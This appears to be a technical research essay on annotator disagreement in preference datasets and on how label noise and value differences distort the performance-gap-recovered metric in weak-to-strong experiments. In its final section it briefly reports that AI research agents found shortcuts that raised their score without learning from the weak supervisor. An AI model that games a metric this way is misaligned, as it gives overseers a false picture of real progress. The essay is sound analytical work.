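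Homan and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger sample of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, some of them in India. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two had strong effects. East Asian women, for example, were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe. The largest differences were between phases of data collection, in which the team showed different conversations and recruited raters differently.

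The low DICES scores may not be a pure measure of value disagreement, for two reasons. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" marked the whole conversation as unsafe. If a rater has a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, a perfectly safe conversation has about a 15% chance of being marked unsafe. On the other hand, Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one sign of unreliability. They checked such raters by hand before removing them, but this kind of screen can still remove careful raters with unusual views.

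A rater's country may matter more than race does within the United States. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive 4,554 social media comments were, with about 24 ratings per comment. North American raters had an agreement score of 0.143 with one another and 0.110 with everyone else. For raters from sub-Saharan Africa, the scores were 0.142 and 0.104. Both gaps remained significant after the statistical correction. Raters from India and culturally related countries agreed with one another only slightly more than with everyone else (0.103 and 0.099). Even within the most cohesive regions, raters disagreed a great deal.

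### When people choose the questions, and when researchers choose the answers

The raters in DICES and D3 judged text that someone else had selected, whereas participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) started their own conversations with language models. The study included 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 models. Participants wrote a prompt, scored replies from up to four models and continued with the one they liked best. Many of their 8,011 conversations were about subjects such as abortion, religion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

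Participants in PRISM rated answers to their own prompts, so the data cannot show how often two people would disagree about the same pair of replies. Participants did prefer different models, however. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking also changed a good deal between random samples of 100 people. In the US sample, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models shown.

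Participants also differed on how much a chatbot's values should matter. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of several chatbot qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people gave similar scores. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so ratings near 30 and near 80 were both common.

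A preference dataset can only show disagreements that the available replies let annotators express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If both replies are secular, the annotators may agree on which is better written, and the dataset won't show that they wanted different kinds of answers.

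The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to measure what people would choose from a wider range of replies. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts. Every prompt came with an ordinary reply from a Llama model and three replies selected by the researchers to span a range of values, such as traditional, secular and balanced. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly toward each combination of values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their answers leaned secular and individualist, and the range of their answers covered only 41% of the human scores. Under ordinary sampling, 60–80% of sets of four replies contained none that expressed traditional values or none that put security first.

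The survey probably overstates how much people's settled values differ, because it places each person on a value scale using only a few choices, about seven if the prompts divide evenly. Scores based on so few choices would vary somewhat even if everyone had the same underlying tendencies. The finding about the set of replies offered doesn't depend on this. Annotators who choose between two similar replies from the same chatbot may appear to agree about values only because the replies don't differ on them.

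The same team then built the Community Alignment dataset, in which a model writes four deliberately different replies to each prompt. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so researchers can study how people across countries disagree about the same replies.

### How consistent people are with themselves

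None of these studies had the same people label the same pairs twice, which would test directly for slips. The nearest substitute is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM in which 530 participants from 52 countries returned about two years later. Each talked to four models side by side, then scored the conversations from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. The highest-scoring conversation was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

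In almost a third of trials, then, the same person gave two different answers about the same conversations in one sitting. The two question formats may explain some of this, and choosing among four conversations is harder than choosing between two, so the figure isn't comparable with the 63% and 73% for the early assistants. Still, two annotators may disagree without any lasting difference between them, because one or both found the replies hard to tell apart.

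People's views on general principles were more stable. When the returning participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half revised it when given the chance, but most of the changes were small.

PRISM-X also tested whether learning each person's preferences helps. One model was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings combined, and another had an added component trained on each individual's ratings. Participants who saw an opening reply from each of the four models chose the individualized one 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%. After full conversations, the individualized model's average score was about 1.5 points higher on the 100-point scale. Either people's preferences in these conversations had much in common, or about 45 ratings per person were too few for the model to learn the differences.

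Participants shared a preference for long answers. Each additional 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. High agreement between annotators can therefore come from shared bias as well as shared good judgment.

### Measuring the annotator's discretion

Buyl and colleagues use the legal term *discretion* for annotators' freedom to decide which principle takes priority when two conflict. They compare annotators to judges, who apply general laws to cases that the laws don't settle. To measure discretion, they took 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech," from an earlier project that had asked members of the public what rules a chatbot should follow. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies in test data from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. For each principle separately, it judged which reply followed the principle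 better, or whether there was no difference.

Each pair falls into one of three classes. The principles that favor a reply may all favor the same one (consensus), they may favor different ones (conflict), or no principle may favor either reply (indifference). Conflict occurred in about 15–20% of pairs. For the consensus cases, the researchers define an annotator's *arbitrariness* as

$$\Pr(\text{annotator picks the other reply} \mid \text{the principles are in consensus})$$

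counting only cases in which the annotator had a preference. It was 28.9% for the human labels in HH-RLHF and 14.4% for the general preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF.

The measure can't establish that the annotators were at fault, though its name suggests they were. A worker may have made a mistake or followed a good principle that isn't among the 21, a list the workers were not shown. GPT-4o may also have misjudged the replies. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also went against GPT-4o's consensus on HH-RLHF, in 15.6% and 9.3% of cases. GPT-4o itself did so in less than 1%, as expected when the same model sets the standard.

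When principles conflict, Buyl and colleagues count how often the human label sides with each one. HH-RLHF workers tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over being helpful or protecting free speech, but no principle was favored every time. Individual workers may have been torn, or each may have had firm priorities that differed from other workers'. Each pair has only one label, and the labels come from a large pool of workers, so the counts would look the same either way. The method can therefore find conflicts between principles, but it can't distinguish them from disagreement between workers about values.

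### Would better guidelines remove the disagreement?

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that on some tasks, but not others, much of the disagreement comes from faults in the procedure that clearer instructions might mostly fix. They call disagreement *noise* if it obscures a true label, as when a tired annotator miscounts the words in a document, and *signal* if it comes from the beliefs and experiences that people have to draw on to answer at all.

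Kraus and Kroll think the kind of disagreement to expect depends on the task. Counting words has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Saying what an image shows usually has a right answer, but some images are ambiguous. Identifying sexist language draws on the annotator's outlook, and reasonable people will differ. Kraus and Kroll recommend training, practice rounds and short sessions for all these tasks, since annotators make mistakes in subjective tasks too. They then recommend keeping the disagreement that remains instead of resolving it by majority vote.

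A single preference comparison can involve all of these classes of disagreement, including matters of fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is wrong, and matters of outlook, such as the tone of a refusal. Guidelines can therefore reduce disagreement considerably. A rule to choose the shorter of two equally informative replies would settle many of the splits over length that Zhang and colleagues found. The lower arbitrariness in PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators worked from 19 written categories of harm, is also consistent with guidelines helping. This evidence is weak, however, because those annotators had help from an AI system, which might by itself bring labels closer to GPT-4o's judgments, and because the two datasets contain different conversations.

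The expert labels in DICES also suggest that some disagreement comes from different standards. For each of the 350 conversations, a specialist in online safety gave a verdict and five other experts checked it. Aroyo and colleagues report that this label differed from the majority of ordinary raters in 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes would have gone in both directions, so the experts were evidently applying a stricter standard. Part of their work is writing rater guidelines, so they could probably have taught the raters this standard and removed much of the gap.

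But that would make the raters better at predicting the experts without showing whether the experts' standard is the right one. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who classified television programs by how violent they were. The researchers wrote rules precise enough to produce high agreement among coders, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a lawman, and few viewers would have agreed with that.

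No study described here had people label the same pairs under loose and then tight instructions, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement guidelines could remove. Such an experiment would also need to ask annotators for their own opinions, because people who follow the same rules might give the same label while still disagreeing about what is harmful. Under a strict enough definition of harm, for example, even annotators who see nothing wrong with smacking a dog might mark the same reply about disciplining a pet as harmful as everyone else does.

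## What disagreement does to the performance gap recovered

If annotators often disagree about which reply is better, even an excellent model will often contradict the gold label. But PGR compares three models on the same labels, so the ratio stays the same if disagreement shrinks the differences between them in proportion. Disagreement distorts PGR, and so could help explain the poor results on reward modeling, only when it follows some pattern, such as when one group of annotators holds a view that another rejects.

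### How well a perfect model could score

Start with a simple assumption: in every pair one reply really is better, and each annotator picks it with probability *r*, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement *A* is

$$A = r^2 + (1-r)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked 16 experts to compare pairs of long AI-written research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The formula gives an *r* of about 0.83, so a model that always picked the better report would match a single expert about 83% of the time. This is more often than the experts match each other, because two experts can disagree when either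 one makes a mistake, whereas this model and an expert disagree only when the expert does.

Lv and colleagues instead call the 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for models trained on their labels. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this common machine learning idea by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labeled items with considerable randomness, and a simple model learned from their labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The model did better because it always gave the likelier answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the other one. It usually still did better when the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes, but it could lose this advantage if it lacked information they used.

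The 83% limit assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that the experts always agree on 42.8% of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They would agree on half of the coin tosses, or 28.6% of all pairs, which again makes total agreement 71.4%. But no model can predict a coin toss, so the best possible score against one expert would also be 71.4%. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give a limit between 71.4% and 83%. As long as the annotators come from the same pool, the limit can't be lower than their rate of agreement.

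Three votes per pair can't show where in that range the limit lies. With two options, the votes are either unanimous or split two to one, and the rate of agreement determines the share of unanimous pairs. Both situations above would produce 57.1% unanimous pairs, and telling them apart would take at least four votes per pair.

Tasks with more than two options have a similar problem. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on a collection of texts labeled for emotion, with about 3.4 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimate ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method. Correcting for careless labeling lowered the bottom of that range to about 20%.

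### When the test labels are majority votes

Lv and colleagues did not score their models against single experts. Each test label is the majority vote of at least three, and a majority is more reliable than one person. If all pairs are equally hard, the chance that at least two of three experts pick the better report is

$$r^3 + 3r^2(1-r) \approx 0.92$$

A perfect model would then score about 92% instead of 83%. But if all the disagreement comes from coin-toss pairs, the majority vote is random too, and the limit stays at 71.4%.

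The best model in the study matched 65.7% of the majority labels. Lv and colleagues infer that it has closed most of the gap to the human limit and that ambiguous pairs account for most of its remaining errors. Both inferences would be right in the coin-toss case, where a score of 65.7% means choosing correctly on about 87% of the clear pairs. If all pairs are equally hard, the same score means picking the better report only 69% of the time, so the model still has much to learn. The experts agreed more about law reports than arts reports, which suggests that difficulty varies, but not that it varies as sharply as the upper-bound claim requires.

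Confusing single labels with majority votes can also make a model look better than it is. For *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 203 travel specialists compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries. Three specialists judged each pair, with "neither" as a third option. Agreement was 71.7%, and a three-option version of the formula gives an *r* of about 0.84. They use this value to convert their scoring system's 60.3% match with the expert labels into an estimated true accuracy of 68.9%. But the conversion is for labels from one annotator, and they measured the 60.3% against majority votes. On the same assumptions, a majority of three would be right about 96% of the time, which lowers the estimate to about 62%.

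In HH-RLHF, each gold label is a single worker's choice, so the single-annotator formula is the relevant one.

### Why random errors cancel out

Suppose a model picks the better reply with probability *m*, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the annotator's. It matches the gold label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$mr + (1-m)(1-r) = (2r-1)\,m + (1-r)$$

For any model better than chance, this is lower than *m*. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows a related result, that accuracy against pooled labels can be a lower bound on accuracy against the unobserved truth.

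The formula is a straight line in *m*. Subtracting one model's measured accuracy from another's removes the constant (1 − *r*), and dividing one difference by another removes the factor (2*r* − 1):

$$\frac{(2r-1)(m_{\text{student}} - m_{\text{weak}})}{(2r-1)(m_{\text{ceiling}} - m_{\text{weak}})} = \frac{m_{\text{student}} - m_{\text{weak}}}{m_{\text{ceiling}} - m_{\text{weak}}}$$

Suppose a weak supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. If the test labels are right 83% of the time, the measured accuracies are about 56.6%, 63.2% and 69.8%. The ceiling looks about 10 points worse than it is, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to about 13, but the student still closes half of it.

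Random errors make PGR less precise. The measured differences between the models shrink by about a third, while the chance variation from testing on a limited number of pairs stays about the same. An experimenter would need about 2.3 times as many test pairs to measure the gap with the same relative precision as on perfect labels.

The cancellation applies only to errors in the test labels. The weak supervisor and the ceiling also train on gold labels, and errors there can change what the models learn. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study training labels that are flipped with equal probability on every pair, and labels that are more likely to be flipped when the two replies are closer in quality. They prove, in a simplified model of training, that a system can still learn almost perfectly from labels with many random flips if it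 has enough data and the cases are easy to tell apart. Harder cases need far more data. A small supervisor and a large ceiling could therefore lose different amounts of accuracy from the same bad labels, so PGR could rise or fall.

### Errors that fall unevenly

Test-label errors also fail to cancel if they are concentrated where the student does unusually well or badly. Suppose the ceiling beats the supervisor by 20 pairs in every hundred, 10 of them clear cases and 10 close calls. The student recovers 8 of the clear cases and 2 of the close calls, so its true PGR is 50%. If the labels are always right on clear cases but right only 75% of the time on close calls, the measured advantage on close calls is halved. The measured gap is then 15, the student's measured gain is 9, and the measured PGR is 60%. For a student that recovered 2 clear cases and 8 close calls, the measured PGR would be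 40%.

Annotators' errors can also follow a pattern that a model can learn. If annotators in a hurry tend to pick the longer reply, a model that has learned to favor length will make the same mistakes, and the test will count them as correct. The ceiling model, which is trained directly on the annotators' choices, may learn this habit better than the student does. Part of the gap would then come from a bias the student isn't meant to learn.

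### Two groups with different opinions

The same thing can happen when nobody has made a mistake. For example, raters from different regions differ somewhat in what they find offensive, and each group may have judged carefully. Suppose groups A and B label the same 100 test items, agreeing on 80 and giving opposite answers on the other 20. An experimenter uses A's labels as gold for both training and testing. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

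| Model | Matches on the 80 agreed items | Matches with A on the 20 disputed items | Total against A | Total against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 56 | 10 | 66 | 66 |
| Strong student | 64 | 11 | 75 | 73 |
| Ceiling trained on A's labels | 66 | 18 | 84 | 68 |
| Ceiling trained on B's labels | 66 | 2 | 68 | 84 |

The student gains 9 of a possible 18 items when scored against A's labels, so PGR is 0.50. It gains 8 of 10 on the agreed items (PGR 0.80) and 1 of 8 on the disputed items (PGR 0.125). The student has learned most of what the two groups have in common and almost nothing of what sets A apart, so it would be misleading to read the overall PGR as half of what the ceiling could teach it about the task.

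Of the 9 items the student fails to recover, 7 are disputed. Most of the unrecovered gap therefore consists of A's distinctive opinions, and whether the student should recover them depends on whose values it is supposed to serve. When the same student is scored against B's labels, with a ceiling that has learned B's opinions equally well, it gains 7 of 18 items, for a PGR of 0.39.

For members of B, the student is also a better model than the ceiling trained on A, since it matches them on 73 items and the ceiling matches them on only 68. If a new training method raised the student to the ceiling's 18 matches on the disputed items without changing its answers on the agreed items, PGR against A would rise from 0.50 to 0.89. Against B, the student would then match only 66 items, the same number as the weak supervisor, so it would lose its advantage over that supervisor.

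The result changes again if the labels come from a mixture of the two groups. If a member of A or B labels each item with equal probability, every model matches the labels on an average of 10 of the 20 disputed items, whatever it has learned. Those items then add nothing to the expected gap, and PGR is 0.80, as on the agreed items alone. Differences of opinion within a pool of annotators can thus behave like random error, even when every annotator answers with care. They lower PGR when the pool leans one way and the ceiling model can learn that leaning, but the student doesn't pick it up from the weak labels. A like-minded pool could therefore produce a lower PGR than a divided one.

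### When the gap is small

PGR is also sensitive to sampling error when the ceiling model scores only slightly higher than the weak supervisor. If a test has 2,000 pairs and the two models choose differently on a quarter of them, chance alone would typically shift the measured gap by about one percentage point. When the true gap is 20 points and the student gains 10, that error moves PGR only from 50% to about 48% or 53%.

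The gap is often much smaller than that. In the experiment on UltraFeedback, the student gained about 1.7 points out of 2.4, for a PGR of a little over 70%. With the same student gain, PGR would have been 50% if the gap had been one point larger and 121% if it had been one point smaller. An error that lowered the gap by two and a half points would have made both the gap and PGR negative. This sensitivity is how Le and colleagues could obtain a PGR above 1,500% from ordinary models. Averaging PGR across datasets doesn't help much, because a single near-zero gap can outweigh all the other results.

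Le and colleagues also report the raw gain, which is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, in percentage points. It isn't a ratio, so a small denominator can't inflate it, but random label errors do shrink it. If the labels are right 83% of the time, a real gain of three points shows up as about two, so raw gains on a carefully labeled dataset and a carelessly labeled one aren't directly comparable. PGR corrects for that difference but becomes unusable when the gap is small.

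### How much noise can explain about reward modeling

Noisy labels could explain the low accuracies, between about 60% and 72%, that Burns and colleagues found on the ChatGPT comparisons. The labelers for OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT models agreed 73% of the time, which corresponds to an *r* (the probability that a label is correct) of about 0.84. If the ChatGPT labelers were equally reliable and their errors were random, a ceiling model with a measured accuracy of 72% would choose the better reply about 82% of the time, and a supervisor with a measured accuracy of 60% would do so about 65% of the time. The true gap would be nearly 18 points instead of 12.

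If errors in the test labels are random, a student that recovers a tenth of the measured gap also recovers a tenth of the true gap. Such errors therefore can't explain why PGR was about 10% on this task and often above 50% on the language tasks. Imprecision is also unlikely to explain the difference, because chance would have made some results much higher and others much lower, whereas Burns and colleagues found low PGR for nearly every combination of supervisor and student.

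The labelers' distinctive opinions could produce a PGR this low, but only if they made up most of the gap. On the language tasks, students often recovered half of the gap. Suppose they did the same for judgments that most people share, but recovered none of the gap due to the labelers' distinctive opinions. For PGR to be 10%, those opinions would have to account for 80% of the ceiling's advantage over the supervisor. This is possible in principle, since the ceiling trained on a great many of these labelers' choices.

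Other results make it unlikely that differences of opinion alone explain the low PGR on the comparisons. In chess, where the best move doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, so weak supervision can fail even on factual tasks. Generative finetuning also raised PGR on the comparisons without showing the student any of the labelers' choices, which suggests that part of the problem lay in how the student represented the task. Even with early stopping added, more than half of the gap remained. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that remainder comes from differences of opinion, because the comparisons are proprietary and Burns and colleagues do not report separate results for pairs on which labelers agreed and disagreed.

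## Whether recovered preferences carry over to other labels

A student model that has learned what makes replies helpful or harmless in general should also predict other annotators' judgments of other replies. A few weak-to-strong studies test this by training on one preference dataset and scoring on another. Students usually keep some of their improvement, but they fall well short of models trained on the new dataset's own labels. Most of that shortfall appears even when students train on gold labels, so weak supervision is not the main cause. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from differences between annotators, because the datasets also contain different questions and answers.

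### Six datasets and two kinds of preference

Le and colleagues used three datasets for helpfulness: HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, which they call Anthropic Helpful. For harmlessness they used PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and the other half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic Harmless. They worked with two pairs of open models. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised a Qwen model with 8 billion.

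In each run, the researchers trained the weak supervisor, the strong student and the strong ceiling on a single dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from the other two datasets of the same kind. They report averages over three runs.

The next two tables show how often the large Llama model agreed with each dataset's labels after training on gold labels, without weak supervision.

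| Helpfulness: trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

| Harmlessness: trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
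| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 61.0%, while a model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scores 72.6%. Training on HelpSteer3 instead therefore lowers the score by nearly 12 points. Random errors in the test labels can't have created this difference, because they would only shrink it. The HelpSteer3 model scores 79.3% on its own dataset, 18 points higher than on Anthropic Helpful, but this gap overstates the loss from changing labels because Anthropic Helpful is harder for any model to predict.

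The model trained on HelpSteer3 also did little better than a rule that always picks the longer reply. It scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, where the worker chose the longer reply in about 59% of the pairs.

### How much of the loss comes from weak labels

Le and colleagues measure how far a student trained on a source dataset *S* falls short of a ceiling model trained on the target dataset *T*, when both take *T*'s test. They split this shortfall into two parts:

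$$A(\text{ceiling}_T) - A(\text{student}_S) = \big[A(\text{ceiling}_T) - A(\text{ceiling}_S)\big] + \big[A(\text{ceiling}_S) - A(\text{student}_S)\big]$$

Here *A* is accuracy on *T*'s test labels. The first bracket is the accuracy a strong model loses by learning from the source dataset's gold labels instead of the target's. The second is the further accuracy it loses by learning from a weak supervisor instead of gold labels.

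For example, a Llama student that learned from a weak supervisor trained on HelpSteer3 gets 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, 18.2 points below the 72.6% scored by the model trained on Anthropic Helpful. The change of dataset accounts for 11.7 points of the gap and weak supervision for 6.6 (the two don't add up exactly because of rounding).

Weak supervision usually matters less than it does in this example. The first part averages 5.22 points across both model pairs and all 12 combinations of source and target. The second part depends on how the student learns from the weak labels.

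| Training method | Lost even with gold source labels | Added by weak supervision | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
| Confidence-based | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| SEAM | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 |
| ANCHOR | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

The naive method trains the student on the weak labels. The confidence-based method adds the term from Burns and colleagues that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. In SEAM, the strong model uses principles to write reasons for and against each reply, and the weak model then chooses the label.

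Le and colleagues, who developed ANCHOR, suspect that pretraining gives a model broad features that help it judge replies, and that training on one dataset shifts those features to fit the dataset's peculiarities. ANCHOR therefore keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalizes the student when its internal representation of a reply moves too far from the copy's. The ceiling models were apparently trained without this penalty. If so, the figure of 0.23 reflects both the harm from weak labels and the benefit of a better training method, so it doesn't show that weak labels are almost as good as gold ones.

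The average loss of 5.22 points also combines very different results for the two kinds of preference. Calculated from the published accuracies, the loss is about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The low figure for harmlessness depends on an oddity in one dataset, so we can't conclude from this difference that people agree more about harm than about help.

On PKU-SafeRLHF's test, the large Llama model scores 89.3% when trained on that dataset's own gold labels, 92.6% when trained on Anthropic Harmless, and 96.5% when trained on RAIL. The Qwen model shows the same pattern. The "loss" here is therefore negative, by as much as seven points, which lowers the average. Without PKU-SafeRLHF as a target, the average loss for harmlessness is 5.9 points. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF do badly on the other two datasets.

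Le and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps most of PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs differ obviously in harm, which a model can learn to recognize from any of the datasets, while PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels are less consistent. A model trained on a dataset's own labels does not always predict those labels best, so a model trained on other labels may exceed the "strong ceiling" in a weak-to-strong experiment.

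The PGR of 1,537.5% comes from this dataset. The small Qwen supervisor scored 87.97% and the large ceiling model 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points, or about one pair in a test set of 1,222. The student, trained with the confidence-based method, scored 1.23 points above the supervisor, so it appeared to recover about fifteen times the gap. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student scored 0.39 points below its supervisor.

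### Gains at home and gains elsewhere

A student can have a high PGR on the dataset it learned from and carry over its gains to one other dataset but barely to another. The Llama student that learned from UltraFeedback with the naive method had a PGR of about 73% on that dataset. It beat its supervisor by 5.8 points on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels beat the same supervisor by 10.5 points, so there was plenty of room for a larger gain. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, while people labeled the other two datasets, so how much learning from GPT-4's ratings helped the student predict human judgments depended on whose judgments they were.

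A student can also do worse than its supervisor on the dataset it was trained on but better on another. When the Llama student was trained on HelpSteer3 with SEAM, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 was almost 16 points below its supervisor's, a very poor result by PGR. On Anthropic Helpful, its accuracy was 62.9%, which was 10 points above its supervisor's and also higher than that of the large model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels.

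ANCHOR avoids most such trade-offs. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of improvement on the training dataset and on other datasets. But it did not help the Qwen models transfer what they learned from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where the small supervisor scored 59.4%, the large model trained on gold labels 58.4%, and the ANCHOR student 56.8%. Learning HelpSteer3's preferences better, even from gold labels, did not make the large model better at predicting what Anthropic's workers preferred.

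These differences affect how well the students choose good replies, which is the purpose of a reward model. Le and colleagues had the Llama students pick the best of four replies to prompts from UltraFeedback, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. With naive training, the student that learned from UltraFeedback picked the top-rated reply 53.6% of the time. The students that learned from HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful did so about 45% and 44% of the time, respectively.

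### What else changes with the annotators

The datasets differ in much more than who labeled them. The average prompt in Anthropic Helpful has 162 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average preferred reply has 56. In HelpSteer3, the averages are 565 and 389. A model trained on HelpSteer3 is therefore trained mostly on long conversations with long answers, then tested on Anthropic Helpful, where the answers are a few sentences long. The annotation policies also differ, and each half of Anthropic Helpful's training data contains about 57,700 pairs, more than six times as many as each half of HelpSteer3's.

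Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and say that their experiments "do not disentangle the contribution of each factor." The 5.22-point loss therefore does not measure how much annotators' values differ. Some of it would probably remain if the same people had labeled all six datasets under the same instructions.

Other experiments show that changing the material can matter a great deal even when the standard of judgment stays the same. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, tried to train Llama models to favor particular values, such as traditional or secular ones. They kept the PRISM prompts, the GPT-4o judge and its standard the same, and changed only the sets of replies that the judge chose between. When the replies came from ordinary sampling, the trained models beat the originals on the chosen value little more often than chance. When a model wrote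 the replies to express different values, the trained models won about 70–90% of the time. The ordinary replies were too similar for the judge's choices to show which standard it was applying.

Weak-to-strong training can also fail on unfamiliar data when the task does not involve values. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs, then used it to label damaged versions, such as blurred ones, for training a larger model. The damage did not change the correct labels, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. For 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, the larger model ended up less accurate than the small one.

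Jeon and colleagues then tried a similar mismatch with preferences. Their weak models learned from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and labeled pairs from the harmlessness half. They used those labels to train a larger student chatbot, and GPT-4o judged its replies in comparisons. The supervisor won 59.8% of the time, the student 61.4% and the ceiling model 67.0%, for a PGR of about 22%. When the weak models had learned from harmlessness data instead, PGR was 23%.

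The mismatch made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence that a sense of helpfulness carries over to harmlessness. Students in the mismatched condition had three times as many training examples, which could have hidden a drop in performance. The score also came from GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether the student agreed with the people who labeled the harmlessness data.

Jeon and colleagues raised PGR in the mismatched condition to 59% with a method called RAVEN. The student learns from three weak models, starting with the examples on which all three agree and then learning how much weight to give each model. The weak models are meant to represent annotators with different backgrounds, but they differ only in their random seeds. The researchers doubt that this captures the diversity of human annotators. All three models learned from the same gold labels, so they can make different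 mistakes about those labels but had no chance to learn different values.

Features that datasets share, such as a link between reply length and preference, can make preferences seem to carry over when they haven't. In all three of Le and colleagues' helpfulness datasets, the preferred reply is the longer one in 56–59% of pairs. In the harmlessness datasets, it is the longer one in only 34–43%, perhaps because a short refusal often does less harm than a long answer. A model that had learned only to favor long replies would beat chance on every helpfulness dataset, and one that had learned only to favor short replies would beat chance on every harmlessness dataset. Accuracy on new labels is therefore better evidence that a model has learned helpfulness in general when the new dataset doesn't share such shortcuts with the old one.

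### The 97% result on other labels

In the experiment with the highest PGR on chat preferences, AI agents reached 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. This experiment, by Wen and colleagues, partly tested whether recovered preferences carry over to other labels. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels pool several people's judgments. Some of the test data came from the same two datasets, and the rest came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models. Wen and colleagues do not describe how the labels in those benchmarks were made, which a reader would need to know to judge what agreement with them means.

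The single reported PGR covers the whole test, so the 97% doesn't show how well the student did on the unfamiliar part. The agents had unlimited submissions, so they could adjust their methods to the new labels as well as the old ones. They also found shortcuts to a higher score that did not depend on learning from the weak supervisor.

A stricter test applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and programming tasks that were not used in the search. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 94% in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second had 75% in mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor in programming. These results concern the training methods rather than any model's preferences, because the researchers trained a new supervisor and a new student for each task and scored them against that task's own labels. A method that works on many datasets could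 still produce models that each fit only the dataset they learned from.

On Anthropic's own production data, the method tested gained only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 78% in the original search, and a different method reached 97%. Before any training, it compares each weak label with the strong model's own preference and corrects labels that look wrong. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too faint to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences too simply, so a better version might still work. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models they were found on.

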